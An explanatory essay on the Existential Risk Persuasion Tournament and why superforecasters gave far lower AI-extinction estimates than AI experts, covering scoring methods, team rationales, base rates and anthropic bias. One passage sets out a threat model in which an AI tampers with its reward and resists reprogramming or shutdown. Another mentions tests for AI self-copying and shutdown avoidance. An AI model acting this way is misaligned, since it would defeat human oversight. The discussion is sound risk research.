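# Lack of precedent and the superforecasters' low estimates of AI extinction risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

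## What did the tournament ask, and what did the two groups answer?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a four-month forecasting exercise on threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to improve people's forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022 and reported the results in July 2023. FRI asked many questions, including how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction by 2100. People with strong forecasting records gave a median answer of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. Specialists in AI gave a median of 3%, or about 1 in 33. The two groups gave these answers after months of arguing with each other, with cash prizes for the most useful contributions.

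Earlier estimates of this kind came mostly from individuals. The best known was in *The Precipice* (2020), where the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at 10%. That category is broader than extinction because it includes any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, explained the motive for the tournament in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that many people cited Ord's figures, but they were one person's estimates, and nobody had systematically asked a large group the same carefully worded questions.

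A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster counts to get it. In the United States, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, the annual risk of death was 1 in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks (counting from 1970 to 2007), 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the reference class takes judgement, since counting only 2001 would make terrorism look far deadlier. Mellers and colleagues add that many of the risks that matter have no reference class, perhaps because the event has never occurred. Extinction caused by AI is one of the clearest examples.

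Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first identified them in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, they were the project's top 2%, scored 30–40% better than the forecasters as a whole, and tended to break hard questions into parts and look up base rates, or how often similar things had happened before. Their record comes from questions that are answered within a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. The people behind the 0.38% estimate had therefore built their reputation partly by using base rates, on questions where base rates were available.

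### Participants, questions and stages

The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar reverses these two figures in a post written jointly with FRI, but the post's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks, 12 specialists each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. On the AI questions, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists, roughly 30 people.

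The extinction question covered AI wiping out humanity or cutting the world population below 5,000 by 2030, 2050 or 2100. A separate question covered catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Karger told Rodriguez that FRI spent about six months on definitions because "risk from AI" in the earlier literature could mean anything from people finding it annoying to everyone dying.

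Each participant first forecast alone. FRI then grouped superforecasters with superforecasters, and experts with experts from all the fields, and asked the teams to revise their forecasts. Next it merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other directly. In the last stage, every team could see the other teams' forecasts and update again. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants also explained their reasoning at each stage, writing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and those votes decided the cash prizes.

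### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for accuracy. FRI could do that for the questions due by 2024 and 2030, so it set aside grant money for bonuses and used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast *p* by (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and by *p*² if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.7, so reporting a higher or lower number costs them money on average.

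None of this works for questions about 2100. Few people would think harder today for ten dollars in eight decades, and nobody could be paid if humanity went extinct. FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of AI extinction by 2100 is 1%, and guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 0.5% and the experts' 4%. Ben thinks the chance is 0.2%, and guesses medians of 0.2% and 0.5%. The actual medians are 0.38% and 3%, so Ana gets the better score because she was closer on both. She gets that score within months, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of her own 1% forecast.

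Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why skill at this game should be linked to accuracy by describing two separate teams of elite forecasters, each trying to predict the other's median. If the people on the other team are careful and the teams cannot collude, the best clue to what they will conclude is the evidence they are looking at, so a forecaster's best prediction of their answer is his or her own best answer. The organisers want rules with a single equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), in which everybody studies the question and reports honestly. The rules therefore have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

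Reciprocal scoring depends heavily on whose views people are asked to predict. Karger gives the example of predicting a random New Yorker's view on a complicated topic, where one might as well say 50%. There is some evidence that the method works with a better target. Karger and his co-authors split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them short-run questions with checkable answers. One group had no incentive for accuracy, one earned money for being right, and one earned money for matching what superforecasters would say. Both paid groups beat the unpaid one and did about equally well. This is encouraging for questions that resolve soon, but on questions about 2100 the target group may share a mistake, and reciprocal scoring would then reward people for reproducing it.

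The 0.38% and 3% medians come from participants' personal beliefs, which FRI collected with no money attached. FRI paid for separate predictions of what the two groups would say, but its report concentrates on the personal beliefs. Hadshar lists incentives among the advantages of the XPT over ordinary expert surveys. This advantage applies only indirectly to the long-run medians, because the payments gave people a reason to study the question but nobody earned more for a good personal forecast.

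### The forecasts

Hadshar reports these medians, from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts. The ratios and differences follow by arithmetic.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI extinction** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |
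| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |

As the horizon lengthens, the gap between the two groups' extinction estimates shrinks as a ratio, from 200 to 8, but grows more than a hundredfold in percentage points. Neither measure is better in general. Anyone weighing costs and benefits multiplies the probability by the harm, so the expected harms differ by the same ratio as the probabilities. With eight billion people alive, 0.38% comes to about 30 million expected deaths and 3% to 240 million. Percentage points matter more to someone with a threshold, such as the policymaker in Karger's example who wants the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. The risk is already below that level on the superforecasters' figure, but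 would have to fall by more than half on the experts' figure.

Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe, meaning that AI kills a tenth of humanity, suggests that superforecasters saw about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe by 2100 would end in extinction, and experts 25%. This is a rough calculation, since the middle person on one question need not be the middle person on the other. The groups differed more on the chance of a catastrophe in the first place, and that roughly sixfold gap accounts for most of their eightfold gap on extinction.

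Debate did little to close the gap. In the private first round, the median forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were about 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. By the end they were 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6. The ratio fell from 12 to 8, but Karger rounds both to ten and treats this as no change. All of the narrowing came from the experts. The superforecasters' median also fell, moving away from the view the experts were arguing for. The shift is statistically significant by the usual test if the forecasts are treated as independent, but Karger puts little weight on that because much else happened during those months, including news that may have made people less worried.

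The peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views. It attributes this to people looking for evidence that confirms what they already think, which they do more freely when no result in their lifetimes will embarrass them. That may be right, but more mundane explanations are also possible, and they affect how much the medians can be trusted as measurements.

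### How much weight the numbers can bear

One explanation is fatigue. A participant who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. They also described working in a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users and reading notes that seemed rushed. Another participant pointed out that superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when no one was required to post. 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

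Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, partly accepts this criticism. He says some exchanges were very good, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But he says any study of busy people could be accused of low effort, and participants in earlier studies of these risks engaged less. His stronger argument is that sceptics and worriers in a later FRI project spent 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and still barely converged. That makes it hard to believe that a livelier forum would have closed the gap in 2022.

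A more serious limitation is that the experts' 3% median comes from a particular circle of AI specialists and doesn't represent AI researchers in general. FRI wrote to laboratories, university departments and think tanks, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and screened about 500 applicants. Karger calls the group a convenience sample of people with relevant knowledge who were willing to give four months to the exercise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has worried about AI for years. In the tournament's own survey, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year.

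A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a reason the expert figure may be too high. Superforecasters routinely join forecasting tournaments, but doing so is unusual for academics, so those who agree may be unusually open to odd ideas. Karger replied that selection could have biased either group in either direction. The most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risk. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong and the exercise would be no fun. If many others felt the same, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and even 0.38% overstates what that community believes. He is less concerned about selection among the experts, whose answers resemble those in earlier surveys. Results so far also give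 no clear reason to defer to either group. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

The medians also shift noticeably with small changes in who answers. Hadshar reports extinction forecasts for only the participants who filled in a survey after the tournament, with medians of 0.225% for 78 superforecasters and 2% for 21 AI experts. Leaving out ten superforecasters lowers their median by about 40%, so the second digit of "0.38%" is close to meaningless. The ratio between the groups' medians only rises from 8 to 9, so it seems more reliable than either median.

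A survey of the general public casts more doubt on the levels of these estimates than anything else in the project. FRI recruited several hundred people through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked them about the same risks. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known odds and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, though they had been given no new argument or fact about AI.

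One reading is that most people have no feel for small probabilities, say "2%" when they mean "very unlikely", and give a truer answer once they have a scale to read from. Karger tried this on his interviewer, Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the real figure of around 1 in 50,000. But sting deaths, unlike AI extinction, have a known frequency that a guess can be checked against. When FRI repeated the public survey without the lowest reference probability, several people chose the lowest one remaining. They may have meant only that the risk was as small as the list allowed them to say, in which case the answer of 1 in 30 million reflects the list at least as much as anyone's belief about AI.

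It is unclear how much this affected the tournament's results. Superforecasters who wrote one in a million for 2030 were evidently not limited to the 1% end of the scale, and the two groups gave almost the same tiny figure for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which can be estimated from the geological record. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a weaker effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another reader replied that a weaker effect could still be large. A thousandfold drop would be much smaller than the public's, but it would turn 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000. As of September 2024, when the interview came out, FRI had not yet run the test on either group.

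## Which reasons did the forecasters give, and how much did lack of precedent weigh?

Each team in the tournament had to write a rationale summarizing its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar quotes nine teams, numbered 336 to 344. People with low forecasts for AI often appealed to the past, but in several ways, and many of their arguments had nothing to do with precedent.

### Appeals to the past

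Some members of team 341 appealed most plainly to precedent. They thought killing nearly everyone would be so hard to organise that it was very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". They argued the same way about killing a tenth of humanity. The quoted passages don't give the base rate they had in mind. If they counted only events that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, it was zero. A broader count could include plagues and world wars, but those are precedents for mass death, and a forecaster would still have to judge how often mass death would lead to extinction.

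Members of teams 336, 337 and 340 pointed to the record of predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They said that AI had fallen short of forecasts before and that bold claims by people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had not come true. Team 340 advised taking AI experts' predictions "with a grain of salt" because the experts had so often expected progress too soon. These failed forecasts are a precedent for AGI arriving later than predicted, which would leave fewer dangerous years before 2100, but they are not evidence about how dangerous AGI would be once it existed.

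By 2022, some forecasts had also underestimated AI progress. Members of team 343 noted that particular areas of AI had often advanced faster than experts predicted. Team 344 cited a tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most of the AI benchmarks. Nevertheless, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, says in an account quoted by a reader under Hadshar's post that many other superforecasters suspected recent progress was more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He says he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. This is only one participant's impression, and he formed it while arguing for the other side.

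Team 339 argued that people tend to underrate defence when they forecast without a base rate. It is easy to picture an AI-designed virus in 2080, but harder to guess what vaccines and monitoring people will have by then. A long record of such attacks would include the times that defenders won. Without one, forecasters have to allow for defence themselves and may forget to. On this view, the lack of precedent is a reason to distrust frightening scenarios rather than evidence that they won't happen. But the quoted passage offers no evidence for the tendency, and people could just as easily fail to imagine new methods of attack.

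### Reasons that do not need a precedent

Team 339 thought that perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Team 344 observed that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members. An AI would have to search every small island and jungle village, and members of team 343 saw no reason for it to bother. They compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which pose little threat to an AGI. Members of team 336 added that while an AI was preparing by taking over mines, chip supplies and robot factories, the armed forces of several nuclear powers would be trying to stop it.

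These are good reasons to think extinction less likely than catastrophe, but the experts seem to have allowed for them almost as much as the superforecasters did. As their medians showed, the groups disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill a tenth of humanity, which doesn't depend on whether a remote village would survive. The most common argument for low forecasts therefore probably explains little of the disagreement.

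Other arguments bear more directly on catastrophe. Several teams doubted that scaling laws, the observed patterns by which AI models improve with more computing power and data, would hold. If they broke down, AGI might have to wait for a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. Some participants expected governments to regulate AI once it looked dangerous. Team 344 saw no reason to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, since nuclear warfare involves delays that make very fast decisions useless. Members of team 337 questioned what an AI would gain by attacking people. They suggested it might prefer to control people as a resource, or look for materials in space, where machines have an advantage over humans. They also thought that other AIs could keep a dangerous one in check.

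Lack of precedent was one of several reasons the forecasters gave, and nobody measured how far it moved their forecasts. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) searched the rationales for arguments that seemed frequent or influential. In a post on the nuclear questions, FRI warns that some participants contributed more to the rationales than others, and that an argument could influence people without anyone writing it down. The later teams also mixed superforecasters with experts, so an argument for a low forecast didn't necessarily come from a superforecaster. Someone who started from "this has never happened" might still have written about logistics, because there is more to say about logistics.

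### The case for higher forecasts

Participants with higher forecasts were impressed by the pace of progress. Team 339 saw decades of success and no clear sign of slowing. A member of team 344 listed four systems that Google and its sister company DeepMind had announced in 2022: PaLM for language, Minerva for mathematics, AlphaCode for programming and Imagen for pictures. This person thought that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have given very low odds on any of these abilities arriving by 2022, and that after such surprises, only someone very confident in their own theory of intelligence could insist that AGI was still far away.

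Members of team 343 were struck that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. If abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, developers may not know what a model can do until they run it. Team 336 worried that quadrupling the size of a model might produce AGI without warning, when companies and society were unprepared for it. Several teams added that AI might then speed up its own development by contributing to AI research.

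Team 341, drawing partly on its AI expert, gave the most detailed account of why an AI might act against people. Developers train some AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for doing well. A capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down. The system could foresee that, and could protect its reward only by stopping them. An AI with no ill will could therefore still have a reason to take power away from people. The argument depends on the system caring about the reward itself and being able to win the struggle. Participants with low forecasts especially doubted that it could win.

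Team 338 replied to the point about remote villages that an AI set on preventing metal from corroding might lower the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere, without concern for anything that breathes it. The AI wouldn't have to find people in remote places to kill them. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the two sides would have to settle whether an AI could change the whole environment or would have to kill people one group at a time.

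Team 336 thought there might be few chances to correct mistakes, because engineers usually learn from failures, but a first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI could be the last. Team 344 worried that safety research was falling behind, and pointed out that Hypermind's forecasters had *over*estimated progress on the one benchmark related to safety, though it acknowledged that this was a single data point.

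Participants with higher forecasts also expected people to hand control to AI willingly, because it would be more efficient and convenient. Members of team 338 thought armed forces would want AI in nuclear decisions so that they could respond faster to a suspected attack. Team 344 thought speed was useless there, but both teams could be right, since armed forces may want a faster response even if it doesn't help them.

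### Comparing AI with other risks

The groups agreed more about risks with a historical record, as we would expect if the lack of precedent were driving them apart. The table compares superforecasters with specialists in nuclear risk and AI. For natural causes, it uses the figure that Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris for domain experts.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
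|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural causes by 2100 | 0.0043% | about 0.004% | about 1 |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The experts agreed with the superforecasters about asteroids and other natural threats, which counts against Karger's earlier idea that the experts might be more worried about everything.

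Superforecasters and nuclear experts differ more in their forecasts of nuclear risk when the outcome is less like anything that has happened. Their forecasts for the 2030 question were close, though this may be luck, since only four nuclear experts answered it. People have used nuclear weapons in war, but nobody has observed a nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. The Forecasting Research Institute identifies disagreement about nuclear winter as a major reason the two groups' extinction forecasts differ.

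Participants disagreed about the base rate for nuclear catastrophe, even with nearly 80 years of history. Most who gave one said zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted those bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some excluded them because the Second World War was exceptional. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Those who started from zero did not agree on how to turn it into a probability.

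The lack of precedent leaves room for disagreement, but it doesn't show which group it influenced more. The superforecasters may have given low estimates because nothing similar had happened, or the experts may have given high ones because there was no record to constrain them. The superforecasters' ranking also suggests that they didn't simply assign lower probabilities to newer threats. They thought AI extinction was about five times as likely as nuclear extinction and nearly 90 times as likely as extinction from natural causes, although AI was the newest of the three threats. For catastrophe, however, they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to be the cause.

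### Supposing that AGI arrives

The superforecasters expected AGI later than the experts did, which may partly explain their lower estimates of extinction risk, but both groups' median dates fell decades before 2100. The tournament asked when an advanced AI system with a long list of abilities would exist, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the median answers were 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts.

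In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change. Hadshar reports that this raised the median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The two groups' estimates should have converged if they had disagreed only about when AGI would come, but the ratio between their medians fell only from about 9 to 6, and the gap in percentage points grew from 1.8 to 5. Disagreement about timing therefore seems to explain a small part of the gap.

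The assumption of very fast economic growth made more difference. When FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 world output had risen at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, the medians were 1% and 3%, a ratio of 3. This fits another forecast from the tournament, in which Karger says AI experts gave a 25% chance of growth that fast at some point before 2100 and superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. The groups may roughly agree about when AI will be able to do most kinds of work but disagree about how suddenly it will change the world.

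These comparisons are rough, partly because the questions differed. The tournament's question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the survey's was about the probability of "human extinction" given AGI, with no further definition. Read literally, the survey question covers every cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields, the same as the survey answers that assumed AGI. Most respondents probably took the survey question to be about AI, but some of the apparent rise may come from its broader wording.

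Group medians also don't combine like one person's probabilities. For a single forecaster, the chance of extinction must be at least the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of extinction given AGI. Someone who said 0.225% overall and 1% given AGI by 2070 would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less. The median date of 2060 for advanced AI seems to imply a higher chance, but the medians need not contradict each other, because they come from separate questions that defined advanced AI differently.

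### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, FRI studied the disagreement further through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents try to work out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, so the sceptics can't be taken to represent superforecasters in general.

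The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Events outside the project contributed to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Members of each group could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

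The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the forecasts of the median pairing of a sceptic and a concerned participant by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

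The effect is so small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, even though it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Karger adds that the project tested cruxes one at a time, so several surprises together might move people further. Theoretical arguments for AI risk typically didn't persuade the sceptics, but a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would have changed their minds. In a sense they were asking for a precedent, though a much smaller one than an actual catastrophe.

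The two sides were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause at least one of a broader set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. If the annual risk were constant, the sceptics' 30% over 1,000 years would come to about 2.7% by 2100, though this covers a much broader set of outcomes than their 0.12% forecast.

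Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction look unlikely. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had arrived and less intelligent ones had died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Both sides were reasoning from different parts of the past. As Matthews (2024) pointed out in *Vox*, someone who starts from the fate of other species will expect the optimists to show why humans would survive, while a sceptic will expect the worriers to show why this century should be so unlike earlier ones.

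One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought the lack of precedent might explain why the concerned side relied more on arguments with many steps. Sceptics can point to the historical record, while anyone predicting a break with it has to explain how the break would happen. A superforecaster from the original tournament agreed, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

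## Does the absence of a precedent justify a low probability?

Team 341 appealed to the base rate without explaining how it applies to AI. The full argument might run like this:

1. In roughly 300,000 years, nothing has caused human extinction.
2. When a kind of event has never happened in a long record, it is unlikely to happen in any short period that follows.
3. Extinction caused by AI is an event of that kind.
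4. Nobody has evidence about AI strong enough to outweigh the record.
5. So AI is unlikely to cause human extinction by 2100.

The fact that something has never happened over a long period is good evidence that it will remain rare, as long as the causes at work stay the same. The dispute is about whether that record covers AI, and whether anyone has good enough reasons to set it aside. Concluding that extinction is unlikely also doesn't favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the AI experts' 3%, because an event with a 3% chance is unlikely too. Choosing the lower figure requires a numerical estimate of how unlikely extinction is.

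### Why start from the record?

People have often predicted the end of humanity, and every prediction whose date has passed has been wrong. Someone who dismissed all such warnings without reading them would have been right every time so far. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The collider has run for much of the time since, and this has not happened.

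There is also good reason to distrust detailed stories about the future. Jacob Steinhardt points out in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, an undated draft, that most are too specific to be probable. A story with five steps, each 60% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only an 8% chance of coming true. But several stories can end in the same disaster, so a low chance for each doesn't guarantee a low chance of the disaster.

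Steinhardt, who works on AI, counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population in under a decade. All were wars, famines or epidemics. He estimates from the pattern of death tolls that an event killing 10% happens about once in 500 years, which would mean a 14% chance of one by 2100. No new technology has caused such a catastrophe by itself, so he thinks AI's newness alone should hardly raise the estimate.

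Steinhardt starts from the base rate of past catastrophes, but he also asks what their causes had in common. Many could multiply and adapt, as germs do, or were groups of people coordinating to seize land or power. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt to new data and perhaps learn to coordinate. Steinhardt therefore puts the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity within 25 years 10 percentage points higher than the 5% he would give without AI. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was much lower, at 0.73%, so starting from base rates doesn't necessarily lead to a low forecast.

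Critics of base rates still have to say what they would use instead. In an exchange quoted in *contra hanson on ai risk*, a defender of historical trends, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, complains that his opponent calls these trends arbitrary but can "offer no other basis for estimating such rates". The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish which historical rate to use.

### Turning a clean record into a number

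Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior).

For a given *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. Likewise, the average chance of *n* + *m* quiet years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years will be quiet, given that the last *n* were: (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

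The tournament took place in 2022 and asked about 2100, so *m* is 78. The first two rows of the table apply the formula to years. The other two apply the same rule to cases, using rough counts from the blogger Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023).

| Reference class | Record | Result of Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Years of human existence | 300,000 years, no extinction | 0.026% by 2100 |
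| Years since the first nuclear weapons | 77 years, no extinction | 50% by 2100 |
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 inventions, none wiped out humanity | 1% for the next invention |
| More intelligent species that arose from earlier ones | 12 cases, the earlier species died out in all of them | 93% for the next case |

None of these is a serious forecast. Under the uniform prior, a 90% annual chance of extinction is as plausible beforehand as a 0.001% chance, and with no record the odds of extinction in the first year are even. A record of 300,000 years is long enough to outweigh that assumption, but 77 years is not, so the 50% result comes largely from the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1 and lowers the first two results to about 0.013% and 29%.

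The answers depend far more on the reference class than on the prior. Changing the prior roughly halves them, whereas switching from all of human existence to the years since 1945 multiplies them by about 1,900. The formula also assumes a constant chance per year, although people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow as the systems improve.

Alexander calls the argument over which class to use "reference class tennis". Sceptics choose inventions and worriers choose successor species, but both classes have faults. Most inventions, such as the plough, can't act on their own. Steinhardt notes that a species can disappear by gradually evolving into a new one, so some of the dozen successions may not have been exterminations.

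A narrower reference class may be no better. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But those deaths involve current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

The median superforecaster evidently didn't just apply a base rate for extinction. The 0.38% forecast is about 15 times the estimate based on 300,000 years of human survival, so the superforecasters must have given some weight to reasons for thinking AI is more dangerous than anything in that record. Someone who says the risk is low because nothing like this has happened must first argue that AI resembles the dangers humanity has survived, and the base rate was supposed to make such an argument unnecessary.

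### Does human survival tell us anything about AI?

Humanity's long survival is strong evidence about the risk from dangers that have been present all along. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to set an upper limit on the total risk from natural causes, including undiscovered ones. If the annual risk had been above 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The three researchers think the true figure is probably below 1 in 87,000, which comes to less than 0.09% over 78 years.

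This also shows why the rates of lesser catastrophes can't simply be extrapolated to extinction. In Steinhardt's data, disasters that kill ten times as large a share of humanity are about ten times as rare. Extending that pattern would give extinction a 1 in 5,000 chance each year. At that rate, our species would almost certainly have died out long ago, so the pattern must break down somewhere short of extinction.

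The limit on natural risk doesn't apply to new causes of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer "no similar guarantee" for dangers our ancestors didn't face. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their 1-in-14,000 limit. They also say people should be cautious about dismissing the risks of future technologies, including artificial general intelligence.

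A defender of the low estimates can reply that humanity's survival shows resilience as well as luck. Humans have lived through ice ages and epidemics, and now occupy almost every environment on land. That record should lower the estimate for any new threat that works by making the world harsher, but it is less reassuring about an opponent that could plan around people's defences. The large mammals that died out after humans arrived had also survived many changes of climate. Steinhardt's figures show that Africa lost only 5% of its large mammal species in that period, perhaps because those species had evolved alongside humans, while Australasia lost 67%.

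Nobody can find their own species' extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of disasters that leave no observers. The same problem affects the record of failed predictions of the end of humanity, because anyone alive to check them will find that they all failed, however dangerous the past was.

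Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. Suppose extinction typically comes within 1,000 years, while a species typically needs a million years to develop science. The few species that developed it before dying out would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a history of around 1,000 years, whereas humans look back on at least 200,000. In the simplest model, where the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias only raises the strict limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

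The correction could be much larger if science always took a fixed 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then see a long record of survival, however high the risk of extinction. The authors find a fixed delay implausible. They note that some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so it seems possible that science could have started earlier.

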